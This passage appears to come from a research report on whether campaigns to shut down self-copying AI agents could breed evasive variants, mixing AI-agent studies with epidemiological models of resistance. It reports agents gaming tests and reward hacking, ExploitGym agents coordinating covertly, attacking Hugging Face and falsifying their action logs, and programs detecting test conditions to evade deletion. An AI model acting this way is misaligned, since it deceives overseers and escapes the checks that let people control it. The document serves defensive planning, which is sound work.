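### What copies can inherit when the weights stay fixed

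An AI agent has parts besides its weights that can change. The 2026 survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* divides an agent into its prompt, memory and weights, and describes systems that improve through written feedback while the weights stay frozen. *DarwinX* (2026), from the software company Salesforce, also counts tools and control flow among the parts that can vary while the model stays the same. Its system keeps an archive of these variants and selects among them by measured performance. The paper says it means "natural selection" literally, but people wrote the selection rule, so the process is closer to breeding than to what would happen among self-copying agents spreading outside human control.

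A self-copying agent could pass on differences of this kind. The worm built by Guan and colleagues carries its own code to each new machine, and its agents sometimes rewrote that code. Copies inherit such a change only if the agent sends them the rewritten version instead of the original. An agent's tools can change too, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents which keep whichever tools perform best may discard their safety tools. Inheritance is not automatic, however. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) lists the inheritance of behaviour among its prototype's weaknesses.

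*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on written instructions. The researchers studied texts that persuade an AI agent to adopt an idea and pass it on. In one set-up, an agent carrying such a text exchanged messages with a fresh agent. The system then wiped both agents' conversations, leaving only their files, and any newly persuaded agent went on to meet another. The researchers followed some texts through ten such steps.

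Many texts kept spreading while their content changed. One began as a claim that the agents depended on American technology and ended as a remark about the Linux computers they ran on. Texts that included instructions to copy them word for word kept their content much better and spread at a roughly constant rate from step to step. Accurate copying prevailed, as it did in Hintze's populations, although here the researchers had chosen the texts partly for how well they kept their content.

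Agents that stored the text in their start-up file, which the system loads into their instructions each time they start, passed it on in 55% of attempts. Agents that stored it in another file passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it. A defender who restores an agent's start-up file may therefore remove an inherited behavior that clearing the conversation would not.

The same study also found limits to this kind of inheritance. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune, and some warned agents persuaded carriers to delete the text. On an imitation social network, only a version that relied partly on ordinary malware spread. The researchers found no very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents. They did report some evidence that the texts adapted under selection over longer runs.

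### Programs that recognised the test

The experiment most like a shutdown campaign is older than today's AI agents. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, was studying small self-copying programs under high mutation rates. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes the experiment in its collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs.

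The programs could copy themselves faster if they performed certain tasks. Ofria wanted to study their robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop the population from evolving to copy itself faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent.

Copying rates stayed level at first, but then began to rise again, although every faster mutant should have been gone. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave the programs the same inputs. The programs had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying when they appeared, so they passed the test and copied themselves quickly once they were back in the population.

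Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The programs could no longer distinguish the test from the normal environment, so they only sometimes performed the tasks that made them faster. A program that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow enough to pass the test, and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by replacing the separate test with tracking of copying rates along each line of descent, and deleting, in real time, any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

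Mutants that happened to behave differently under the test's inputs survived and passed the difference to their descendants, so the programs did not have to understand the test. Any takedown that removes whatever a fixed scan detects can select for evasion in a varied population of replicators, as detection programmes have done in living organisms. Making the scan indistinguishable from normal conditions removes the cue, but a program could still pass by chance. Repeating the test would make this less likely. A program that looks slow in half of its tests would pass ten independent tests only about once in a thousand tries.

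Ofria's final remedy would be hard to apply outside a laboratory. He could see every program, knew its ancestry and could delete it at once, whereas defenders see only some of the instances and rarely know which instance created which. His account is also a single case, without published figures for how many generations the evasion took. Lehman and colleagues chose their anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, so Ofria's case shows that such evasion can evolve but not how often it does.

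Another anecdote in the collection involves GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software. GenProg limited how much processor time a program could use, and it produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. A takedown that finds replicators by their heavy use of hardware could likewise leave behind those that run slowly or rarely.

### Programs evolved by language models

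The mutations in Ofria's experiment were random, but a language model can propose sensible changes. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen* (2026), a project with MIT, used language models this way in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors share one computer memory and try to crash each other while staying alive. Some warriors copy themselves around the memory to survive.

The method starts with one Core War warrior and evolves a second to beat it, then a third to do well against both, and so on. Over many rounds, the warriors became better at fighting human-written programs that were never used in training, so they had gained some general robustness rather than a collection of tricks against particular rivals. Core War is only an analogy, but a population that has adapted to several kinds of takedown might likewise be harder to remove by a new kind. This goes against the hope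 that survivors of one method will be as vulnerable as ever to the next.

Separate runs also produced warriors that behaved alike but had different code. If replicators converge in the same way, a scan for known code could miss new variants that a check on behaviour would catch.

The game leaves out much of what makes a shutdown difficult. A warrior can't leave the shared memory or hide on a machine that its opponents can't reach. An outside program also decides which warriors to keep. The project therefore shows what language models can add to variation, but not what replicators would do when nobody manages selection.

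### Behaviour that spreads from agent to agent

Organisms inherit mostly from their parents, whereas AI agents can pick up behaviour from any agent whose work they read. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead.

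When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted, 94% did. After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected, 34% still cheated, possibly because the record of a rejected cheat still contains working code. Records of failed evasion could spread evasion in the same way if other agents can read them.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first cheat, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% in networks where they posted warnings.

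The habit did not last well, however. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate test, agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, by contrast, notes from previous copies made later copies much better at a setup task. Practical knowledge may carry over through notes more easily than a willingness to break rules, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle this.

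Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, asked whether a cheat would persist after the agent that introduced it had gone. They built chains in which each agent saw code from the one before, and only the first saw the original cheater's work. When cheats are still rare, their share of accepted solutions changes at each step by a factor of about

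R = *kθ*/*u*

where *k* is the number of examples an agent sees, *θ* is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it solves the problem honestly when none is. Suppose an agent sees five examples and copies a lone cheat 10% of the time. If it can solve 80% of problems honestly, R is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63, and cheating dies out. If it can solve only 40%, R is 1.25 and cheating spreads. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so cheating grows where honest work often fails. A takedown may create similar conditions for evasion, because it makes an agent's ordinary way of working fail.

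The cheats also changed as they passed from agent to agent. In one chain on hard problems, agents added comments justifying the cheat, and these became more frequent and more persuasive. Hu and colleagues then gave code from the chain to new agents as examples before they began a task. Agents that failed their first attempt saw the error report and could revise their work. Among those based on the model Qwen3-235B, 16% cheated while revising if their examples came from the original cheater, compared with 83% if the examples came from the sixth step of the chain. This looks like adaptation without any change to a model's weights. But a small model wrote the original code and a much stronger one wrote the later version, which may explain part of the increase.

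Models vary widely in what they copy. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Hu and colleagues found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in up to 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did unless it received feedback on a failed attempt. In a population of replicators built on several models, some instances might learn evasion quickly while others never do, and selection could act on that difference.

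### Agents that shared a message board

A much larger case occurred by accident in July 2026. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over five days. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to fool the scoring system instead. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, largely to learn how the scoring worked.

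Knowledge spread quickly among the agents. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation with the same title, reports that they developed a universal cheat in four hours. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July and another posted a confirmation, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. By that afternoon, nearly every agent using the board was taking part. Agents also shared a technique for falsifying the record of their own actions, and METR found clear signs of its use in about 7% of the transcripts it examined.

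The board also preserved knowledge when agents stopped running. Its founder gave a file of its research to a newer agent, which later directed hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would inform the rest. Others left automatic traps that reported to the board after the agents had submitted their work and stopped.

Shared learning can also be wrong, as when the agents put great effort into getting past a check of their transcripts that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on. METR's account is limited because the investigators had six days on site and relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read most of the material. The agents METR studied also did not copy themselves. OpenAI had launched them all, and activity on the board fell sharply after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

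### Why learning can outrun selection

Selection can spread a trait only as fast as some instances die and others replace them. In the earlier worked example, each takedown multiplied the odds of finding a stealthy instance by 16. If one instance in 10,000 is stealthy at the start, and the first takedown misses it, the stealthy share is about 0.2% after one takedown, 2.5% after two, 29% after three and 87% after four. The defenders have several rounds to notice the change, and the population has to regrow between rounds.

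Agents can spread a discovery by sharing it, without any takedowns or regrowth. On the ExploitGym board, hundreds of agents adopted a new method within a day, and none had to descend from the agent that found it. Ordinary instances can become evasive this way without defenders first removing most of them. They can also learn from instances that defenders remove, whereas selection keeps only the traits of survivors.

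But defenders can interrupt learning more easily than they can reverse selection. Agents need a channel to learn from each other, and a new agent that starts without its predecessor's conversation loses much of what the predecessor learned. Warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating in Vaid's networks, although a population of escaped replicators might have no honest members to post them. Learning is most dangerous when an agent writes a discovery into the code or start-up instructions that its copies receive, because selection can then preserve the discovery after the channel is gone.

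### What small models and toy worlds leave out

No experiment has yet combined a capable agent with evolution over many generations. Hintze's evolving models could do little besides copy themselves and play a simple game. The smallest model that wrote a working genome had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model Hintze had the resources to reproduce by teaching. Guan and colleagues' worm was far more capable, but it reached at most seven generations in a week, too few to show much about selection on new differences. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats that worm as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation, but by adaptation it means one agent adjusting its attack to the machine it was attacking.

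Small programs may also be a poor guide to how mutation affects large agents. Hintze's argument that replicators will tend to stop changing depends on most changes being harmful, which is true of random errors in code. A large agent can plan an edit, test it and undo it if it fails. If enough such edits help, selection might favour agents that keep changing, and their evolution would not slow down on its own. But an agent that can choose might prefer exact copies to preserve its goals, and selection would then have less variation to act on than it does with simpler programs.

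Experiments have not measured how often a copy of a capable agent differs from its parent in a way that affects removal, or how often that copy's own copies keep the difference. Without these rates, planners cannot tell whether a replicator would produce new evasive variants within days, over years or not at all.

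## Mathematical models of removal and resistance

Biologists have worked out how the success of a removal campaign depends on how often evasive copies arise and on a few other rates. Their models describe *evolutionary rescue*, in which a shrinking population survives because a resistant variant in it grows in number. Alexander, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary rescue*, point out that two separate research communities study this process with opposite goals. Conservation biologists want a threatened species to adapt in time, while doctors want an infection to die out before it can adapt. Defenders trying to shut down a replicator share the doctors' goal, and most of the useful models come from medicine.

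### Evaders that arise during the campaign

Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, model whether a shrinking population adapts before it dies out. After a sudden change, ordinary individuals can no longer replace themselves, and their number falls by a constant proportion each generation. Every birth has a small chance of producing a mutant that can grow under the new conditions, but there are fewer births each generation, and most new mutants die out by chance. The chance that new mutations rescue the population is therefore limited, and often low. It is 3.9% for a population that starts with 10,000 individuals and declines by 1% per generation, if one birth in a million produces a mutant with a 3% advantage over the ordinary type.

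Replicators don't copy themselves in step, so a version in continuous time suits them better. Bozic, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, use one for tumours. Suppose a campaign begins with *N* ordinary instances. Each copies itself at a rate of *b* per day, and defenders remove each at a higher rate of *d* per day. The population then shrinks at the rate *d* − *b*, and it makes about *Nb*/(*d* − *b*) more copies before it dies out. If a fraction *u* of those copies are evasive, and each evader's line of descendants survives with chance *p*, the chance of rescue by at least one new evader is about

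1 − exp(−*N*·*u*·*p*·*b*/(*d* − *b*))

Suppose 10,000 instances copy themselves at a rate of 0.2 a day, with one evader per 100,000 copies and *p* = 0.5. An evader has this value of *p* if it also copies itself at a rate of 0.2 a day and defenders remove it at a rate of 0.1 a day.

| Removal rate of ordinary instances | Copies made during the decline | New evaders expected | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
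| 0.40 a day | 10,000 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.22 a day | 100,000 | 1 | 39% |

The faster campaign removes instances less than twice as fast as the slower one, but it shrinks the population ten times as fast, because the rate of decline depends on the removal rate minus the copying rate. A campaign that barely outpaces copying therefore leaves a long time for new evaders to arise. Half of them arise before the population has halved, which takes about 3.5 days in the faster campaign and 35 days in the slower one.

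Defenders can also shrink the population by stopping it from copying itself. If *b* falls to zero, so does the chance of rescue by new copying errors. *Adapt or perish* (2020) likewise concludes that if a sudden change stops ordinary microbes from reproducing at all, only mutants that already exist can save the population. Blocking connections between machines may therefore be worth doing even before defenders can remove anything. The gain is small if copying only slows down. When Bozic and colleagues compared two treatments that shrink a tumour equally fast, the one that killed cells eradicated the tumour 26% of the time, and the one that suppressed cell division did so 29% of the time.

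### Evaders that are already there

Now suppose that 1 in 1,000 instances is evasive when the campaign begins, so the population of 10,000 contains ten evaders. Each evader's lineage has a 50% chance of dying out. The probability that all ten die out is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, so the replicator survives 99.9% of the time. The result is the same at either removal speed, because removing ordinary instances faster doesn't affect the evasive ones.

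Orr and Unckless (2014) showed in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue* that existing variants matter more than new ones if their share at the start exceeds *u*·*b*/(*d* − *b*), in the notation used here. This threshold is 1 in 100,000 for the faster campaign above and 1 in 10,000 for the slower one, so the outcome of a faster campaign depends more on variants that existed before it began.

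Standing variation, meaning mutants already present before treatment, can cause resistance even to strong treatment. Pennings (2011), in *Standing genetic variation and the evolution of drug resistance in HIV*, estimated that it does so in about 6% of patients who start a combination of three drugs.

The share of 1 in 1,000 is an assumption, and a replicator that varied only through rare copying errors would usually have fewer evaders. The formulas of Bozic and colleagues give a rough estimate. Suppose a single ordinary instance grows into 10,000, with the copying rate and *u* as before, losses of 0.1 a day, and evasion that neither helps nor harms an instance until the campaign starts. The average number of evaders is then 1.7, but about 87% of such populations contain none. The average is this high because an evader that happens to arise early leaves many descendants. One replicator may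 therefore be easy to remove while another with the same error rate is nearly impossible to remove, so experience with the first is a poor guide to the second. Agents built on several models, or carrying different instructions, could have far more standing variation than copying errors produce.

Evasive instances are also rarer at the start if evasion slows their copying. Orr and Unckless assumed that new mutations keep replacing the mutants lost to this disadvantage. In that case, existing variants are more likely than new ones to save the population only if the disadvantage is smaller than the rate at which the campaign shrinks the ordinary population. A trait that barely slows copying when there is no campaign, such as running on an obscure type of machine, is more dangerous than one that slows it a lot.

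### A falling count can mislead

A rescued population first shrinks and then grows, so a graph of its size is U-shaped. In the faster campaign with ten evaders at the start, ordinary instances decline at a rate of about 0.2 per day while evaders grow at a rate of 0.1 per day. On average, the two groups are equal in size after 23 days, at about 100 instances each. The total continues to fall until day 25, when it is about 190, and returns to 10,000 on about day 69.

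Defenders who tracked only the total number of agents would see it fall by 98% over more than three weeks, even though the campaign was failing from the first day. A rising rate of failed removals would reveal the problem much earlier.

If only one or two evaders are present at the start, the rebound tends to come sooner than their average growth rate suggests. Orr and Unckless explain that surviving lines are mostly those that were lucky early on and grew unusually fast. With *p* = 0.5, a surviving line is on average twice as large as a calculation that ignores extinction would predict. Ramsayer, Kaltz and Hochberg observed the U-shape in bacteria under an antibiotic and report that larger and more diverse populations were more likely to be rescued (*Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*).

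### Competitive release

These calculations assume that ordinary instances have no effect on evasive ones. But if both need the same hardware, ordinary instances limit the growth of evasive ones, so a takedown that removes the ordinary instances lets the evasive ones grow faster. Biologists call this *competitive release*. Day and Read (2016), in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?*, use it to explain why resistant strains usually stay rare in a patient until treatment begins.

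Czuppon, Day and colleagues (2023), in *A stochastic analysis of the interplay between antibiotic dose, mode of action*, calculated how competition affects the descendants of a single resistant cell. For a replicator, let *e* be the rate at which defenders remove evaders and *g* the evaders' net growth rate when they have plenty of room. Let *c* be the amount by which crowding lowers the copying rate at the start, and *s* the difference in growth rate between evasive and ordinary instances. One evader's line then survives with probability

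1 / [1 + (*e*/*g*)(1 + *c*/*s*)]

With *e* and *g* both at 0.1 a day and no crowding, this gives the 0.5 used above. If crowding initially lowers the copying rate by 0.1 a day, a single evader's line has a 35% chance of surviving when defenders remove ordinary instances at 0.22 a day and a 43% chance when they remove them at 0.4. Faster removal helps the evader because its rivals disappear sooner. This competitive release matters most when there are very few evaders. With ten, at least one line survives 98.7% of the time in the slower campaign and 99.6% in the faster one.

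Removing ordinary instances frees evaders to spread only if the two compete, and replicators may not. While most vulnerable machines are still uninfected, evaders can spread whether or not ordinary instances are removed. Ordinary instances may even help evaders, as in the worm built by Guan and colleagues, whose agents shared stolen passwords and could use one another's hardware. In that case, removing ordinary instances would weaken the evaders.

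### Why the middle can be the worst choice

Doctors have long advised high doses of antimicrobial drugs to prevent resistance. Day and Read tested this advice with a model in which resistance emerges with probability 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the sum of a hazard from new mutants and a hazard from mutants present at the start. A higher dose leaves fewer ordinary microbes to mutate, which lowers the first hazard, but it also removes the resistant strain's competitors, which can raise both hazards.

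The risk of resistance tends to peak at a middle dose. Without any drug, competition keeps the resistant strain rare, and a high enough dose kills even that strain. A dose in between can kill the ordinary microbes but let the resistant ones grow. Day and Read found a single peak in all their models and argue that experiments support it strongly. The best dose is therefore either the lowest that treats the patient effectively or the highest that the patient can tolerate.

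The formula from Czuppon and colleagues shows how this could work for replicators. The table below gives the chance that one evader's line survives in a crowded population. All instances can copy themselves at a rate of 0.2 a day when they have room, and routine losses before the campaign are 0.1 a day. In the middle column, the campaign doesn't affect evaders at all. In the right-hand column, it raises their removal rate by a tenth as much as it raises the rate for ordinary instances.

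| Removal rate of ordinary instances, per day | Evader escapes the campaign completely | Evader escapes nine-tenths of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 14% | 13% |
| 0.22 | 35% | 29% |
| 0.30 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.40 | 43% | 28% |
| 0.60 | 45% | 21% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 4% |
| 1.10 | 48% | 0% |

If evaders escape removal completely, every increase in the removal rate helps them. If they escape only partly, a rate of about 0.3 a day helps them most. Defenders who can't exceed 0.6 a day would give these partial evaders a smaller chance by removing at 0.12 a day than at their maximum rate, but defenders who can reach 1.1 a day should do so.

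The strongest feasible action is best when it also stops the evaders. Day and Read give the example of modern HIV treatment, which can prevent the virus from replicating at all if patients take their drugs as prescribed. Strong action is also best when the instances don't compete, and when no evaders exist yet, since a quick decline leaves little time for them to arise.

The weakest effective action is best when evaders are present or likely to arise, nothing feasible stops them, and ordinary instances crowd them heavily. People must also be able to tolerate the ordinary instances for a while or have another way to remove them. This last condition is hard to meet. At a removal rate of 0.12 a day, the ordinary population in the table settles at about 80% of its former size. When a low dose worked best in Day and Read's model, the patient's immune system could clear the infection. Replicators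 face nothing similar, except perhaps the gradual repair and replacement of vulnerable machines.

Hansen, Woods and Read (2017), in *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent*, studied containment, in which doctors remove only enough of the ordinary population to keep the total at a tolerable level. This slows the resistant strain when competition from the ordinary population holds it back more than new mutations add to it. If resistance carries no disadvantage, this requires more than *u*(*K* − *P*) resistant individuals, where *u* is the mutation rate, *K* is the population at which crowding stops all reproduction and *P* is the level that doctors tolerate. For a replicator with *K* = 20,000, *P* = 10,000 and *u* = 1 in 100,000, the threshold is 0.1, so even with a single evader, containment would delay failure longer than more aggressive removal.

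Hansen and colleagues found that containment can more than double the time until treatment fails, but that in other cases it brings failure sooner. Even in the favourable case, it may only delay failure, and defenders would have to leave 10,000 instances running. That might be acceptable while defenders prepare a better method if the replicator does little except use electricity, but hardly if it steals data or attacks hospitals. Farmers also try to preserve susceptible pests by leaving some untreated in refuges, but this relies on the pests mating, which replicators do not do.

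### Measures applied together

By using *combined measures*, two or more removal methods applied at the same time, defenders can reduce the initial number of evaders without finding any of them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 instances evades each of two measures. If evading one is independent of evading the other, 1 in a million evades both, and the expected number in a population of 10,000 is 0.01. But if a tenth of the instances that evade one measure also evade the other, the expected number is 1.

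| Measures | Expected evaders at the start | Chance that an evasive line survives, with *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 99.9% |
| Two, independent | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| Two, with a tenth overlap | 1 | 40% |

Even a small overlap between the instances that two measures miss therefore removes most of the benefit of using both. For example, two methods of cleaning a machine are unlikely to be independent if both need the owner's cooperation, because an instance on an uncooperative owner's machine evades both. Defenders gain more from a second measure that fails for different reasons than from a powerful one that fails for the same reasons.

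Bozic and colleagues calculated the effect of overlap for 22 cancer patients, assuming that 50 mutations could defeat each of two drugs. If no single mutation could defeat both, the chance that the combination would fail ranged from 0.1% to 28%, depending mostly on how many cancer cells the patient had. If just one mutation could defeat both, the chance ranged from 68% to 100%. Adding more measures doesn't solve this problem. *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy* (Komarova, Katouli and Wodarz, 2009) modelled leukaemia treatment and found no benefit from a third drug. Bozic and colleagues explain that this was because of resistance shared among the drugs.

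### Measures applied in turn

Suppose defenders apply the same two measures one after the other. The first removes all instances except the ten that evade it. If the second follows immediately, each of the ten has a 1 in 1,000 chance of evading it, and the expected number of survivors is 0.01, as before.

If the ten survivors grow back to 10,000 before defenders apply the second measure, all 10,000 evade the first. If 1 in 1,000 of these also evades the second, ten instances evade both, a thousand times as many as expected without the regrowth.

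The loss is smaller if evasion of the second measure has to arise again through rare copying errors. If one copy in 100,000 gains this evasion through an error, regrowth from a few instances to 10,000 has about a 10% chance of producing a lasting line that evades both measures. This is still about 20 times the risk from applying independent measures together.

Bozic and colleagues found an even sharper contrast for tumours of a billion cells. Giving two drugs together succeeded 99.9% of the time when no single mutation could defeat both, and 26% of the time when one could. Giving the second drug only after the tumour had grown back always failed in both cases.

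Defenders who can't apply two measures at once could use the second while the population is still small. Cancer researchers call this a two-strike approach, and *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy* (Patil, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a problem of evolutionary rescue. *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction* (Dabi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations with populations of about a million cells. The cells died out in more than 90% of cases on average when the second drug began after the population had grown 10% from its low point, and in about 80% when it had grown 150%.

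Whether any cells were already resistant to the second drug mattered more than the exact size of the population. When the switch was made at the best time, the population died out in 99% of simulations if no cells were resistant to the second drug, in 6% if up to 1 in 1,000 were, and in none if resistant cells were more common. Sometimes it was better to continue the first drug slightly past the population's low point, because the cells that had adapted to it were displacing those resistant to the second. The order of the drugs also mattered. At one mutation rate, the population died out about 81% of the time when the stronger drug came first and 61% when the weaker one did.

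Dabi and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that combinations are better. They halved the strength of each drug in the combination to keep the total dose equal, and allowed some mutations to give partial resistance to both. When these mutations were about half as protective as resistance to a single drug, the combination succeeded 10% of the time and a well-timed sequence succeeded 63% of the time. Partly resistant cells could survive two weak drugs, but under one strong drug they declined relative to cells fully resistant to it. This exception applies to a shutdown campaign only if using two measures together forces defenders to weaken both. The two-strike approach is also much less likely to succeed against very large populations, according to work by Patil's team that Dabi and colleagues cite.

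### Replicators that learn or that people redesign

These models assume that evasive variants arise rarely, independently of one another and at a rate that the removal campaign doesn't change. They also assume that an evader passes its advantage only to its descendants. Learning and redesign violate these assumptions in different ways.

In the rescue formula, every new evader comes from a copying event. But an AI agent can also discover an evasive method while it runs, perhaps through repeated attempts like those that Guan and colleagues saw their worm make on difficult targets. If each instance does this at a rate of *a* per day, the expected number of new evaders produced this way is *Na*/(*d* − *b*). That number doesn't fall to zero when copying stops, so network isolation is less effective against agents that learn than against those that change only through copying errors.

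*Evasion in response to the campaign.* Removal itself may make evaders arise more often, because agents can react to it. *Drug-induced resistance evolution necessitates less aggressive treatment* (Kuosmanen, Cairns and colleagues, 2021) models drugs that raise the mutation rate of the cells they attack. In the model, the chance of a cure was highest at a middle dose, even though the aim was to eliminate the cells. This is the opposite of Day and Read's advice to choose one end of the range, because the model assumes that the drug's killing power levels off as the dose rises, while the extra mutations can continue to increase.

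The rescue formula gives a test for whether a harsher campaign is worthwhile. In the earlier example, doubling the removal rate from 0.4 to 0.8 a day would cut the number of copies made during the decline from 10,000 to about 3,300. The chance of rescue by new evaders would therefore fall unless the harsher campaign made evaders arise more than three times as often per copy. How much a harsher campaign would raise that rate in replicators is unknown, but it probably depends more on how much the agents can observe than on how many of them defenders remove.

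*Spread between instances.* If evaders share their methods, as agents did on the ExploitGym message board, *p* may be close to 1, and the number of evaders can grow much faster than by copying alone. Combined measures also lose some of their advantage, since an instance that evades one measure could learn to evade the other from another instance. The arithmetic for independent measures holds only if defenders also cut communication between instances or finish the removal before the methods spread.

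*Loss of the trait.* An agent may use an evasive method once and not again, or fail to pass it on. *Evolutionary Rescue Through Partly Heritable Phenotypic Variability* models mutants that can switch between a form that grows and one that declines. The chance of rescue depends heavily on which form the first mutant takes. Unreliable inheritance should lower *p* for replicators, so it is the only departure on this list that clearly favours the defenders.

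*Redesign by an operator.* A human operator can release a new version just as easily when few instances remain, so the risk depends mainly on how long the campaign lasts. At a net decline of 0.2 a day, 10,000 instances take about 46 days to fall to one, and at 0.02 a day they take about 460. If the operator releases an evasive version on average once every 100 days, at random times, the chance of a release during the campaign is 37% in the faster case and 99% in the slower one. Fast removal therefore matters even more against an active operator than against copying errors. An operator who learns how two measures work can also design one version to evade both.

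## Drug experiments and trials: dose, timing and combinations

The models have conflicting implications for planners, because fast removal prevents new evaders from arising but can help those that already exist. Doctors face the same conflict with drug-resistant infections and cancers, and have tested several ways of handling it on living populations. Some of their results apply to replicators, but others depend on biology that software may lack.

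### The dispute over hitting hard

*Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* (Huijben, Bell and colleagues, 2013) traces the older rule of treating infections aggressively to Alexander Fleming's 1945 Nobel lecture, in which he advised, "if you use penicillin, use enough". The rule is based on the idea that dead bacteria can't evolve, and it is why doctors tell patients to finish a course of drugs after they feel better. In 2011, the biologists Andrew Read, Troy Day and Silvie Huijben challenged it, arguing that aggressive treatment gives the greatest possible advantage to any resistant microbe already present, so doctors shouldn't assume that it prevents resistance.

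In the 2013 study, Huijben and her team tested the challenge in mice infected with two strains of rodent malaria, one of which resisted the drug pyrimethamine. In the first experiment, each mouse received about ten resistant parasites and a million susceptible ones. In the second, the team imitated a new mutation by adding about 25 resistant parasites when the susceptible population was near its peak, a ratio of roughly 1 in 100 million. Treatment began on day six. Light treatment was a single half-dose, moderate treatment was a single full dose, and aggressive treatment was a full dose daily for five or seven days.

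Mice that received more of the drug had more resistant parasites. In untreated mice in the second experiment, resistant parasites almost never reached detectable numbers. The estimated chance that a mosquito would pick up resistant parasites was negligible after light treatment and 162 times as high after aggressive treatment. The aggressively treated mice were no healthier than the lightly treated ones, and in the first experiment they had a second bout of anaemia when the resistant parasites multiplied.

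The factor of 162 is so large partly because the chance after light treatment was close to zero. The team also calculated it from parasite counts in the blood, without feeding any mosquitoes. But de Roode, Culleton and colleagues had already used mosquitoes in *Competitive release of drug resistance following drug treatment* (2004), and found that resistant parasites in treated mice spread as well as if they had never had competitors. *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* (2014) reports the same effect in parasites that are not completely resistant but take longer to clear with the drug artesunate. Their numbers were highest in the most strongly treated mice.

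Every mouse had resistant parasites by design, so these experiments could not show how much aggressive treatment helps when no resistant parasites are present. Huijben and colleagues accept that Fleming's advice is sound if doctors can give enough of the drug to kill every parasite, including the resistant ones, and add that there is then no resistance problem to manage.

For replicators, the mouse results are most relevant when a campaign begins with evaders present and cannot remove them. The results also depend on competition, which Huijben and colleagues define broadly as any harm that susceptible parasites do to resistant ones, including by provoking the immune system. Noisy replicators could harm quiet ones in a similar way by alerting network owners. The owners then patch machines and change passwords, which hinders the quiet instances too. If a takedown removes only the noisy instances,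 owners may relax and the quiet ones may spread more easily. This competitive release can happen without a shortage of machines. Defenders could limit it by persuading owners to keep patching after the alerts stop.

### Keeping ordinary bacteria alive

If ordinary microbes hold back resistant ones, doctors could deliberately keep some of the ordinary ones alive. Hansen, Karslake and colleagues (2020), in *Antibiotics can be used to contain drug-resistant bacteria*, tested this idea with *E. coli* and the antibiotic doxycycline. They put the same small number of resistant bacteria into two vials, then added ordinary bacteria to one, up to a set density. A computer gave the mixed vial just enough drug to try to hold it at that density, and gave the other vial the same doses. The team measured how long each population took to exceed that density.

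The vials with only resistant bacteria exceeded the density limit, 0.2 units on the team's scale, in six to nine hours. The mixed vials, which also contained ordinary bacteria, started with ten times as many bacteria, but all except one stayed below the limit for the whole experiment, which lasted more than 18 hours. When the team halved the limit to 0.1, both kinds of vial exceeded it at about the same time. The vials could hold a density of 0.3 to 0.4 units, so the ordinary bacteria gave useful protection only when the population filled about half or more of the available room.

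By the end, the mixed populations were mostly resistant, so the ordinary bacteria had delayed the takeover without preventing it. The delay also depended on a steady flow of fresh medium, which washed about 0.4% of the bacteria out of every vial each minute, about a quarter of the rate at which the resistant bacteria grow without drug or crowding. Both vials had the same outflow, so the comparison is fair. Without the outflow, however, the resistant bacteria would have kept growing towards the vial's full capacity, well above the limit. Containing a replicator this way would require similar losses, perhaps from owners who reinstall or replace their machines.

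### Pausing treatment in patients

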